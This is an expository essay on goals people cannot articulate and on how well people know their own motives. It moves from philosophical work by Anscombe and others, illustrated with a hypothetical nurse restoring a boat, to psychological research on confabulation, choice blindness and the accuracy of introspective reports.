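# Goals That Cannot Be Put Into Words, and How Well People Know Their Own Motives

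## What is a goal that cannot be put into words?

An unstated aim is a goal or value that guides what a person does, although the person cannot say what it is. Such aims interest philosophers of action because these philosophers usually explain what people do by citing their reasons and expect people to know those reasons. Psychologists have asked people to explain their own behavior and found that some of the explanations are false.

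A hypothetical nurse bought a derelict wooden boat ten years ago and has spent most of her free evenings since restoring it. She has replaced planks, learned to steam oak, and turned down a fair offer for the hull. She can describe the work in detail, but she cannot say what it is for. She has not sailed since childhood and has no launch date in mind. When a colleague presses her for a reason, she says "for the exercise". The colleague has reason to doubt this, because the nurse drives past a swimming pool to reach the shed and uses a power sander when she gets there.

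Real boat owners go to similar lengths. In *Making Time*, a field study of wooden boating in Finland, Jalas (2006) described a Helsinki couple with a sloop from 1935. When small cracks appeared along the edge of the deck canvas, they travelled to Stockholm for the right cloth and fastened it with copper nails from a maritime antique shop. Jalas notes that there were far easier ways to fix a leaking deck, and wonders whether the deck needed repair at all. By the end, one of the couple was exhausted and wanted to launch the boat and sell it. The nurse's silence is not typical of the hobby, since Finnish owners said they were guarding a common heritage, mastering a craft, or doing what they really wanted to do instead of their jobs. One had also noticed that everybody looked at her boat in harbour. But Jalas traces much of what the owners did to standards that they share and hand on with the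 boats, and a newcomer could easily start working to such standards before asking herself why.

### Goals, values and the question "Why?"

A goal (or aim) is an end that a person adjusts their actions to reach. Restoring the boat is clearly one of the nurse's goals, because she cuts a new plank when one splits and moves her evenings of work on the boat when the hospital changes her shifts. She can easily state that goal, but she has difficulty saying what the boat is for. It might serve another goal, such as a summer afloat. Or it might serve a value, which is something she cares about for its own sake. A value can give rise to many goals and, unlike the restoration, is never finished. For example, a person who cares about sound workmanship may restore a boat, keep her chisels sharp and redo a colleague's sloppy bandage.

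Even if the nurse had no further goal, she would still be restoring the boat intentionally. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) identifies intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense where an answer gives a reason for acting. Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, points out that "no particular reason" is an acceptable answer. Anscombe compared it to answering "none" when someone asks how much money is in your pocket, since the question still makes sense when the amount is zero. The question "Why?" doesn't apply when the person did not know what she was doing, as when someone sprays grass killer on a lawn thinking it is weed killer. The nurse knows what she is doing, so the question applies to her, but she doesn't answer "no particular reason" because she thinks there is a reason and cannot say what it is.

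Part of her trouble may come from how her colleague worded the question. "What is it for?" is a question about a future result, and Anscombe held that motives include more than intentions of that sort. People also act from motives that concern the past, such as revenge, and from what she called "motive-in-general", as when a man does something out of friendship. Suppose the nurse restores the boat out of gratitude to the grandfather who taught her to use a plane. Then she has a motive but no further purpose to find, however long she searches.

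### What moved her, and what counts in favour

Anscombe also supplied the standard example for separating two senses of "reason". Someone signs a petition partly out of admiration for the person promoting it. Asked why, the signer admiringly describes something the promoter did, then adds that this is of course no ground for signing, though it was surely one of the strongest influences. Admiration here is a motive, a reason that in fact helped bring about an action, whether or not the person knows it. The petition's merits, if it has any, are justifying reasons, which count in favour of an action whether or not they moved anyone.

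One consideration can play both parts. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks because it will reduce child obesity, which is also a good reason to introduce it. A corrupt minister might bring in the identical tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The case for the tax is as good as before, and it had nothing to do with her decision. (Philosophers often say "normative reason" for what justifies. Many of them also reserve "motivating reason" for a consideration in the light of which someone acts, which leaves out goals and emotions. "Motive" is the looser word and takes in both.)

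Hubacher Haerle observes in *On Self-Knowledge of Motives* that the question "Why did you choose this?" does not settle whether the speaker wants reasons in favour of the choice or the motive behind it. If the nurse's colleague is asking what can be said for her hobby, "for the exercise" is a fair reply, since hauling timber is healthy exercise. If the colleague is asking what has kept her in a shed for ten years, the reply is probably wrong. Somebody whose goal was exercise would change what she did to get more of it, whereas the nurse changes what she does to build a better boat, even when a machine spares her the effort.

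That argument treats a motive as a kind of cause, which philosophers dispute. Hubacher Haerle uses the petition example to defend this view. In a detective story, the gardener can have a motive even though the butler did it, because "motive" there means only that the crime would have made sense for the gardener. The person who signs the petition also knows that admiration actually played a part, and would be mistaken if it had played none. Anscombe, who came up with the petition example, denied that motives are causes. On Singh's reading, she thought that to give a motive is to interpret the action by showing why it made sense from the agent's point of view.

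The hardest cases for Anscombe are those where a person has two reasons and acts on only one. Someone might think of vacuuming early in the morning both because there will be no time later and because the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, yet act only on the first reason. Either would make sense of the vacuuming. Donald Davidson, the American philosopher whose 1963 paper made the causal view standard, argued that only causation could distinguish the reason the person acted on. Anscombe's side replies that a desire can by some fluke cause the very act it favours without the person acting on that desire, so causation isn't enough either. This shows that the causal account needs more detail, but we still need to say which reason the person acted on. The nurse's colleague wants to know this about her, because half a dozen motives would make equally good sense of her evenings. More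 than one motive may be at work, and the signer mentions admiration as one influence among several.

### Four things her silence could mean

The nurse may know what she is after and lack only the words. She can tell by running a hand along a plank that it is wrong, and an hour later that it is right. Ebels-Duggan (2017), in *Beyond Words*, regards articulation, the putting of a goal, value or motive into words, as a separate accomplishment. Her example is a student who has come to love Shakespeare by reading the plays but may be unable to say what makes them great. His appreciation came before any ability to talk about it, and will always exceed that ability, however much teaching and practice he gets. If the nurse resembles this student, then whether she should carry on depends on whether people need to be able to give their reasons before they are entitled to rely on them, and Ebels-Duggan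 thinks they do not.

That kind of goal can be called a wordless aim. A hidden motive is very different, although the two can look the same from outside. The nurse might, for example, be unhappy at home and use the shed to stay out of the house, without ever having noticed this. Her sister could put that motive into one sentence. The nurse doesn't know about it, and she may be unable to discover it by looking inward, since many philosophers accept that people have unconscious desires, in roughly Freud's sense, which they can't find that way. Whether she should carry on then depends on what she would think of the motive if she learned of it. She might be quite content with it, or she might decide that ten years of evenings is a lot to give up to avoid a conversation.

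Or she may not have decided what the boat is for. It could be for sailing, for living aboard, or for her niece, and nothing in her mind or conduct yet favours one of these over the others. Sergio Tenenbaum's *Rational Powers in Action* discusses unsettled ends of this kind, using the example of someone who starts writing a book without having fixed how long or how good it should be, or when it must be done. In a post on The Brains Blog, *Rational Powers in Action I*, Tenenbaum says that people have no other kind of end. He may be right, but ends still differ in how much they leave open. A person writing a book can at least say that she wants to have a book that people will read, while the nurse leaves open nearly everything beyond the hull. She can't find the answer by searching her feelings, because she has not yet made one. She has to make the end more definite, and Henry Richardson's *Practical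 Reasoning about Final Ends* argues that a person can do this rationally, by reflection. She must also work out how much to settle and how soon, since she can plank the hull without knowing what the boat is for but can't fit out the cabin.

The last possibility is a partly grasped value. Perhaps an old boatbuilder's work once struck the nurse as admirable in a way she could not follow, and she has been trying ever since to see what he saw. Agnes Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) uses the term "proleptic reason" for a reason to pursue a value that one knows one does not yet fully grasp. The nurse cannot decide what good boatbuilding consists in, as she could decide to give the boat to her niece. She could also be mistaken, and find that the old man's methods were merely slow. So she has to ask whether his work has the value she suspects, and whether she understands that value better than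 she did ten years ago.

More than one of these possibilities can be true at once. A woman who is avoiding her house may also come to love the work. But advice that suits one possibility can be useless or harmful for another. Telling her to think harder about what she wants might help her settle an open end, but it would do little to uncover a hidden motive. If she has a wordless aim, it might lead her to distrust something she sees clearly.

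### Asking her

Her colleague's method is to ask, so it depends on what the nurse can find out about herself. One way she might do so is introspection, which means learning about one's own current or very recent mental states in a way that is not open to other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) treats those limits as the minimum that philosophers require. People use the word more loosely in ordinary speech, as when they say they are introspecting about why they ended a relationship last month. In the stricter sense, the nurse can introspect the satisfaction she feels tonight at a clean joint, but not why she bought the boat ten years ago. She has to remember that or work it out from what she has done since, and a friend who has watched her all that time could do some of the working out just as well.

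People may explain themselves even when they have little evidence to go on. Confabulation is sincerely giving a false or ungrounded explanation of oneself. The nurse is fibbing if she says "for the exercise" to get rid of her colleague, but confabulating if she believes it only because exercise is the sort of reason people have for strenuous hobbies. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, argues that the poor grounding matters more than the falsehood, since a person with no access to the relevant evidence can still be right by accident. The nurse's answer could therefore be a confabulation even if exercise did play some part.

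The first question is whether an aim that its owner cannot state is a real goal or value, and whether it is reasonable to pursue it. The second is whether asking people for their purpose reveals it. A single conversation with the nurse cannot settle either question. If she has no good answer, she may still have a real aim, because a hidden motive can shape how someone spends her evenings for ten years without her ever mentioning it. A confident answer would not settle the questions either, because she could sincerely say "for the exercise" whichever of the four descriptions is true of her.

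## Why do psychologists think people invent reasons for what they do?

Some psychological research supports a colleague who doubts that the nurse restores her boat "for the exercise." Experimenters have repeatedly influenced people's choices measurably, asked them to explain those choices, and heard explanations that left out the influence. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, social psychologists at the University of Michigan, collected the early experiments and added several of their own. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), they argued that people are conscious of the results of their thinking but have little or no direct access to the processes that produce them. When people have to explain a choice or a feeling, they rely on general beliefs about what usually causes what.

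### Results without causes

Most people can recall their mother's maiden name at once, but when asked how they did it, they can say only that it just came to them. People give reasons for their likings and choices much more readily, and Nisbett and Wilson tried to explain why. They imagined asking a man why he enjoyed a party. He answers that he liked the people there. On their account, he has asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, thought of an obvious answer, and quickly checked that his worst enemies were not there. The check gives him a small advantage over an outsider, but he has not observed the guests causing his enjoyment.

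The theory allows people to be right about their motives. A man who dislikes a stranger for hitting him will name the true cause, because it is obvious and everyone knows that people dislike those who hit them. People should make mistakes when nobody would think of the true cause, or when a more plausible explanation is available.

Norman Maier had already produced such mistakes in 1931. He hung two cords from a laboratory ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. They easily found three ways to do it with the poles, clamps and extension cords in the room, but most missed a fourth, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. After several minutes, Maier casually set a cord moving as he wandered about the room, and people then typically found the pendulum solution within 45 seconds. When he asked how they had thought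 of it, they said that it had just dawned on them, or that it was the only thing left. One, a psychology professor, described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, even under persistent questioning.

Those few may have guessed correctly without introspecting. Maier also tried a decoy, twirling a weight on a cord, and found that seeing it did not help people solve the problem. Some participants saw the decoy before the real hint, and all of them credited the decoy and denied that the moving cord had played any part. Anyone guessing at the source of the idea would pick the decoy, because a weight on a cord looks more like the solution than a bare cord does.

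Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments dealt with more ordinary judgements. In one, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs, some of which were meant to influence their later answers. Students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers doubled from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

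In the experiment that philosophers discuss most, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, possibly because they looked from left to right and held off choosing until they had seen the later pairs. No shopper mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers suggested it, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence shoppers with the smell of the clothes.

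People also said they had been influenced by things that had made no difference. Another 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read it without a passage about the mess in the baby's crib. The scene moved both groups equally, but 86% of those who had read the crib passage said it had made the scene more moving. Students who had not read the passage predicted it would have had that effect.

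Nisbett and Wilson relied heavily on this agreement between an experiment's participants and outsiders. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had asked women to read the file of someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic results, or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant and then said how each detail had affected their judgements. Observers who never saw the file estimated how details of that kind would affect their own judgements. The two sets of answers correlated at between 0.77 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Readers were very accurate about what had affected their judgement of the applicant's intelligence (0.94), and the observers were just as accurate (0.98). The readers' reports of what had made them like her, or think her sympathetic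 or flexible, bore almost no relation to the truth, and the observers did no better. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. They also acknowledged that most of the influences they expected to affect people had no effect, and that many they had dismissed turned out to matter. Their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. This fits their theory, since psychologists presumably start from the same everyday beliefs about causes as everyone else. But studies of situations chosen because people were expected to be wrong can't show how often people are wrong in general. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that someone trained to pay attention might do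 better than their shoppers did if an experimenter interrupted them halfway through a decision.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

These experiments compare groups, which makes it hard to say any particular person was wrong. If a cue raises the share of "Tide" answers from 10% to 20%, about half of the students who gave that answer would have given it anyway, and "my mother uses Tide" may fully explain their answer. A reader of *The limits of introspection*, a summary of the research on the forum LessWrong, raised the same difficulty about an experiment in which people who had taken a dummy pill put up with stronger electric shocks. The pill was supposed to work by leading them to blame it, rather than the shocks, for their symptoms. Only three of the twelve people interviewed said they had blamed the pill. But it may have influenced only those three, and then all twelve were right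 about themselves.

Nisbett and Wilson partly answered this for the word pairs by dividing the number of students who acknowledged a cue by the number they estimated it had swayed. The result ranged from 0 to 244% across the eight target words. For some words, then, many more students said they had been influenced than could have been. The students as a group were bad at recognizing a cue's influence, but it is still impossible to say which of them were mistaken.

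Evidence also comes from individual neurological patients. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the fibres that join the two halves of the brain. Speech usually depends on the left half, and each half receives what appears on the opposite side of the visual field. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a teenager known as P.S. who had had this surgery. They showed a chicken's claw to the left half of his brain and a snowy scene to the right, then asked him to point to pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand chose a chicken, and his left hand, which the right half controls, chose a shovel. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He had chosen the shovel because of the snow, but the left half of his brain, which produced the explanation, had no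 information about the snow.

P.S. gave a false explanation fluently, apparently without sensing that he was guessing. However, the split-brain evidence comes from a handful of patients, and researchers now disagree about how completely the operation divides them. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues described two patients who could report, in words or with either hand, where a shape had appeared on either side. More importantly, surgeons had cut the route by which P.S. might have learned the right answer. His case shows what a person may do when the relevant information is missing, but not how often it is missing in people with intact brains.

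Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden found that healthy individuals can give reasons for choices they did not make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time. Including switches they claimed in a later interview to have noticed, the total was no more than 26%. They did no better when the two women looked very different. The researchers called it choice blindness when people fail to notice that they have been handed the option they rejected and give reasons for choosing it.

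Some of these reasons cannot have been motives for the choice. Someone who had picked a blonde might say that he chose her for her dark hair. Other remarks fitted only the photograph originally chosen, as when a participant looking at a solemn woman praised her smile. Many more were so general that they could have applied to either face. Raters who did not know which photographs had been switched found the explanations equally detailed, emotional and confident whether or not there had been a switch, so a listener could not have used these qualities to tell a false explanation from an ordinary one. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical interpretation, that the ordinary explanations are suspect too. Their results are consistent with this, but explanations that sound alike can have different sources, and the people who praised a missing smile evidently remembered something of what had attracted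 them.

The trick also works with other senses. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, switched jams and teas, and people detected no more than a third of the switches overall. Even when the experimenters exchanged cinnamon-apple jam for bitter grapefruit, people missed at least half of the switches.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the method on opinions that people might be expected to care about more than a choice of jam. They stopped 160 people in a park and gave them a survey, either about general moral principles or about current controversies such as government surveillance of e-mail. A hidden slip of paper then reversed two of the statements, so that a person who had agreed with forbidding surveillance now appeared to have agreed with permitting it. Participants read their answers aloud and explained them. They corrected,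 or later claimed to have noticed, 44% of the reversals in the version about principles and half of those in the version about controversies. But 69% of them let at least one reversal pass, and 53% argued unequivocally against their original opinion at least once. People who thought of their moral convictions as strong were no better at noticing the reversals. Those who had marked a statement at the very end of the scale did better, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals.

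By 2014, researchers had reproduced choice blindness in a variety of domains, according to Taya, Gupta and colleagues in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*. How often people detect the switches varies a great deal. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants caught 107 of 264 altered ratings (40.5%). In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants corrected 61% of 161 altered answers, although 72% of participants missed at least one. The adolescents in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* caught about 10% of the switches at the time, but the figure rose to between 55% and 58% when the researchers asked them later. Many of them may have noticed but been too polite to speak up, or they may not have wanted to admit that they had fallen for the trick once they heard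 about it. Hall and colleagues think that questions of this kind encourage people to claim they noticed more than they did.

People also seem to register some switches without reporting them. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, altered people's answers to political questions in Argentina. Participants were less confident about the altered answers than about the others, even when they did not detect the change. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, report evidence of covert detection in people's pupil size and behavior. "Blindness" may therefore be too strong a word. Some trace of the original choice seems to persist and affect how people feel about the replacement, even though the reasons they give fit the replacement.

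### Why people don't say "I don't know"

Nothing so far explains why people give a reason at all, when a shopper with no idea why she preferred one pair of stockings could say so. People give doubtful reasons even when nobody is listening, so embarrassment at admitting ignorance, which is one suggestion, does not seem to fully explain it. Wilson and other colleagues told participants that writing down their reasons was only meant to organise their thoughts and that no one would ever read the result, and the participants still wrote reasons.

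The philosopher Sophie Keeling uses this fact to argue for a different explanation. In *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* (2018), she proposes that people feel obliged to know their reasons for holding their attitudes and to explain the attitudes by those reasons. The obligation is rational and need not be moral. It is part of what we expect of someone who has a mind of her own. Suppose you prefer a branded yogurt to the supermarket's version. If you explained that the advertising made it look like something sophisticated people eat, your listener would think something was wrong with your preference, even if the explanation was true. Your listener would expect you to give a reason such as the flavour.

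Keeling argues that people want to have met this obligation, and that the wish distorts how they treat the evidence. The shopper gives weight to the thought that sheerness would be a good reason to prefer a pair of stockings. She overlooks that all four pairs look the same and that she cannot remember comparing them for sheerness. This makes her confabulation a mild form of self-deception. The wish also explains why she mentions a merit of the stockings instead of a fact about her habits or psychology, which might have explained the choice just as well.

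Nisbett and Wilson can explain why the shopper finds sheerness plausible, but Keeling doubts that they can explain why people favour reasons especially when talking about themselves. In one experiment, people who described a conflict with a partner, friend or parent gave more reasons for their own conduct than observers did, while the observers more often cited causes such as character. People are also quicker to see bias in others than in themselves. But Keeling acknowledges that nobody has directly tested whether the difference extends to false explanations of attitudes. The private writing isn't decisive either, because the participants were told to think about their reasons, and conscientious people follow instructions whether or not anyone will check. A better test would offer them a box marked "no reason" and count how many ticked it.

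Some people do start by admitting ignorance. When asked why he had taken so much electric shock, a typical participant in the pill experiment said "Gee, I don't really know", then added that he used to build radios as a boy and might have got used to shocks. People also don't have to give a reason for some things, such as a craving for a Bakewell tart. But "no particular reason" would sound strange as the nurse's explanation for a decade of free evenings, even if it were true. If Keeling is right, people who have given a lot of their lives to something, and cannot say why, will be under more pressure than most to come up with a purpose.

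### Does a missed influence make the stated motive false?

Nisbett and Wilson's critics have long argued that the evidence proves less than it seems to. In a 1978 reply, *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, Smith and Miller objected that no result could count against the theory. Nisbett and Wilson could attribute a participant's wrong report to a lack of access to her own mental processes, and a right one to a common belief that happens to be correct. Smith and Miller also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that they defined causes in a way that kept participants from observing them. For example, the effect of position is a pattern across many shoppers' choices, so a shopper who makes only one choice doesn't see it.

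The first complaint is only partly fair, because Nisbett and Wilson did say they would change their minds if participants explained their own behavior more accurately than observers did. But participants could fail that test even if they introspected correctly. A woman who correctly noticed that the applicant's academic record had impressed her would give the same answer as an observer who guessed that it would. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that using this similarity as evidence confounds any test of the theory. They also thought that participants might have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to expect. Nisbett and Wilson had already conceded this about the Updike experiment, and had also conceded that the shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

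Both readers and observers were badly wrong on the remaining judgements. Smith and Miller reanalysed the job-application data and found clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes. They thought the original analysis had used the wrong statistical tests. Nisbett and Wilson's correlations compared average reports with average effects, and averages can hide individuals who were right about themselves. Smith and Miller recommended that psychologists study when people have access rather than whether they have it.

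*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), published in the journal *Philosophy*, defends introspection differently, arguing that sceptics have confused a mental process with its causes. A shopper's decision might consist of feeling the fabric, comparing the pairs and settling on one. The position of the pairs may have influenced her choice, but it was not part of the decision process, so she could not have found it by introspection. The article also argues that sceptics treat reasoning and looking back on a decision as if they were introspection. This criticism is fair if introspection covers only current or very recent mental states. But the defence limits what introspection can be expected to reveal, since a person could describe every step of her decision correctly and still not know her motive.

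Hubacher Haerle argues that people can know their motives. Some sceptics, such as the psychologist Nick Chater, deny that hidden motives exist, while others accept that motives exist but think people are too unreliable to know them. Hubacher Haerle thinks both groups rely on what he calls "the myth of the one true motive", the assumption that each action has a single real cause, so that finding an unconscious cause rules out the conscious one. Actions can have several causes, so the shopper might have chosen her pair partly because it was on the right and partly because she liked the look of it. Or being on the right might have made the pair look nicer to her, which led her to choose it. Either way, "it looked the nicest to me" would be true but incomplete, as all explanations are. According to Keeling, Nisbett himself later allowed that the shoppers might have had the reasons they gave.

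This is a good reply about the stockings. Nisbett and Wilson showed that position made a difference, but they never tested whether the look of the stockings did too. To show that a stated cause did nothing, an experimenter has to remove it and see whether anything changes. Nisbett and Wilson did this with the Updike scene, and readers were just as moved without the crib passage. Maier's decoy was also useless, yet people credited it. Those reports would be wrong even if there were several causes, because the cause people named was not one of them. Still, a student who misjudges why a page of fiction upset him has not misidentified a motive for doing anything, so these results are only indirect evidence about whether the nurse knows her motive.

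Hubacher Haerle admits that choice blindness is a harder case for him. If a man says he chose a woman for her dark hair when he actually chose the blonde, dark hair was not even one of his motives. Hubacher Haerle therefore questions how far the result generalises, since outside a laboratory hardly anyone secretly swaps what we have chosen. But this claims only that such false reports are rare, whereas he could claim that the reports about the stockings might be true. And the swap matters mainly as a way of finding out what people's explanations depend on. If they depended on a clear memory of choosing, more people should have noticed the wrong photograph. In ordinary life, the thing we chose can also change gradually. The nurse chose a derelict hull ten years ago and now has a nearly finished boat, and she could easily explain her original choice by describing what she likes about the boat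 today.

But he concedes slightly too much when he says that the stated motives and the real causes in these experiments must be completely distinct. A participant who likes round faces, and has just chosen between two of them, can truthfully give roundness as a reason whichever photograph he is holding. Only remarks that fit the face he is holding but not the one he chose are certain to be false.

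Hubacher Haerle also considers whether knowing your motive requires identifying a relevant cause of the action, rather than just any cause. He grants that this requirement would make scepticism more plausible, because the position of the stockings predicted people's choices much better than the reasons they gave. He is not fully persuaded by the requirement, and suggests that knowing even the minor causes of what we do could be quite valuable. He adds that the important causes may be hard to find, but that a careful person could still avoid most mistakes. The shoppers had to answer quickly and alone, while people in ordinary life can talk to friends, keep a diary or see a therapist.

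Some such requirement is hard to avoid in the nurse's case. If exercise accounts for one evening in a hundred, "for the exercise" names a real cause but doesn't tell her colleague what he wanted to know. But a cause's importance depends on the alternatives. Position could decide between the stockings because nothing else distinguished them, and it would presumably have mattered much less if one pair had been full of holes. To rank the nurse's motives, someone would have to know what she would do if the boat offered no exercise, if her evenings at home were happier, or if someone else finished the hull for her. She has probably never been in any of those situations, so she would have to work out the answer and could get it wrong.

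## Which of their motives can people report accurately?

Psychologists can't rerun the nurse's ten years of evenings under different conditions, but they can vary the conditions of small decisions by having people choose repeatedly between options that differ in known ways. The results suggest that people know their motives much better than the experiments with stockings and swapped photographs implied. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found that people could often say accurately how much each feature of a home or a film had counted in their choices. But other psychologists found almost no agreement between the motives people claim on questionnaires and the themes of stories they write.

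### Choosing homes and films

Morris and colleagues ran five studies with 1,144 people in the United States. In three of the studies, each participant made 100 choices, either between two homes to rent or between two films. A table described both options on nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each answer, which encouraged them to read the table. Those choosing films later had to watch the trailer of one they had picked.

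Afterwards they rated how much they had cared about each attribute, on a 100-point scale. They also said whether they had used any of three shortcuts: going by a single attribute, weighting several attributes equally, or noting which option was better on each attribute without considering by how much.

Morris and colleagues then used each person's choices to work out how they had decided. Suppose home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.4 and 0.8. Someone who gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20 multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. This gives about 0.70 for A and 0.46 for B, so they choose A. Someone who counts the two attributes equally adds the unweighted scores, gets 1.0 for A and 1.2 for B, and chooses B. Far fewer sets of weights fit 100 choices than fit one. The researchers used a computer to find the weights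 and shortcuts that best fitted each person's choices, and checked the procedure on simulated choosers whose weights they already knew.

Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s generally assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up. Only 40% of these participants did so. The earlier researchers may therefore have counted accurate descriptions of a shortcut as wrong.

The table below compares what people said with what their choices revealed.

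| | Homes (same choices for everyone) | Homes (different choices for each person) | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and actual weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Share who named their full method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Guessing would have given the right method one time in six, so people were better than chance at describing how they had combined the attributes, but most still got some of it wrong. They were much better at saying which attributes had mattered.

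The high correlation surprised experts. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to forecast the results. The average forecast for the correlation was 0.44, and only three expected a figure as high as 0.80. Senior faculty were the least accurate, with a forecast of 0.32. The average forecast for the share of people who would name their full method was 36%, which was almost exactly right.

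These reports were also more accurate than outsiders' guesses, which was Nisbett and Wilson's test. In the other two studies, Morris and colleagues showed each of 421 observers all of one original participant's choices, and paid them according to how well they identified that person's weights and method. The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. The original participants, who earned nothing extra for accuracy, averaged 0.80 and 0.57. So outsiders could work out a good deal from the choices alone, but the people who made them had some further source of information.

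That source may have been prior self-knowledge rather than introspection. A participant who already knew that she hates small homes could have relied on this instead of noticing what she did during the task. Morris and colleagues doubt that such knowledge explains the whole advantage, because people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate, and observers with backgrounds similar to the chooser's did no better. But the researchers accept that they have not ruled it out.

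Individuals' accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the questionnaires on which people rated their own insight predicted who would do well. If the same is true of the nurse, her confidence in an explanation gives her colleague very little evidence that it is right.

### What the list of attributes left out

Unlike the nurse, the participants had help. The table named nine attributes and the later questions named them again, so nobody had to work out what might have mattered or put it into words. (Morris and colleagues did first ask people to describe their method in their own words, but the paper does not analyse those answers.) The researchers also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that questions would follow. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to remember.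 Excluding them lowers the averages only slightly, so they do not account for the result. However, the correlations were weakest for films, where only 15% of people relied on one attribute.

Participants had to report only the influences on the list. The researchers shuffled the order of the attributes and of the two options so that position could not distort the results, but they did not ask participants whether it had affected them. A participant could have reported all nine weights perfectly without knowing that she leaned towards the home on the right. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers failed to report that kind of influence. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible, because people may know how much weight they gave to the considerations in front of them and be unaware of what else affected them. Morris and colleagues suggest testing this by shifting people's weights with subtle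 visual cues and seeing whether they can report the change.

Even a perfect set of weights doesn't fully explain a choice. Someone may know that size mattered most in her choice of home but not know why she wants a large one. She might want room for her children, or to show her brother that she can afford it.

### When a report can be trusted

Long before these experiments, Ericsson and Simon tried to explain in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) why some reports of thinking are accurate and others are not. They argued that people can report the few things they attend to while working on something, which are held in short-term memory, but not steps that never entered it. Somebody multiplying 17 by 45 in her head can report working out that 7 times 45 is 315. But when she adds 3 and 4, the answer comes to her without any steps to report.

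Reports should therefore be most accurate when people think aloud during a task, or describe it as soon as it is over. Accuracy also depends on the question. Ericsson and Simon recommend asking what someone remembers of a particular occasion and letting her tell it freely. If she has to explain herself, summarise many occasions, or say what she would have done in other circumstances, she must go beyond what she remembers and theorise. They cite a wartime study in which researchers asked returning pilots to recall a particular time when they had felt disoriented, and then what they had seen, heard or felt that brought it on. If the researchers had asked what causes disorientation in general, the pilots would have given their theories instead.

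Under good conditions, the reasons people report can be extremely consistent with what they do. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, the reason people gave for each placement fitted it on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. Sorting cards by a rule is about as favourable a case as anyone could design, since a person has to have the rule in mind to follow it.

Ericsson and Simon thought that most of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence came from conditions that were bad for accurate reporting. The readers of the Updike scene had to say how a passage had changed the scene's effect on them, which they could not remember because they had read only one version. The people who took electric shocks were told that they had taken more than average and were asked why they supposed that was, and it isn't clear that they were being asked to remember anything. These are good objections to the questions,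 but they don't make the answers accurate. People ask each other why they did things all the time in ordinary life, and the person who answers usually doesn't realise that she has moved from remembering to guessing.

One weakness of the theory is that when a report is wrong, Ericsson and Simon can say that the person never attended to the relevant information, just as Nisbett and Wilson could say that a correct report came from a belief that happened to be right. To test the theory, researchers need independent evidence of what people attended to. Ericsson and Simon acknowledged that the experiments in Nisbett and Wilson's review provided little such evidence, and that they could only speculate about those experiments.

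People in Morris and colleagues' study reported more accurately than the theory would suggest. They were asked about 100 choices at once and offered ready-made answers, which Ericsson and Simon had warned against. One explanation is that many participants settled on a method early and stuck to it. Ericsson and Simon allow that people who use the same procedure every time may be able to report it without recalling any particular occasion.

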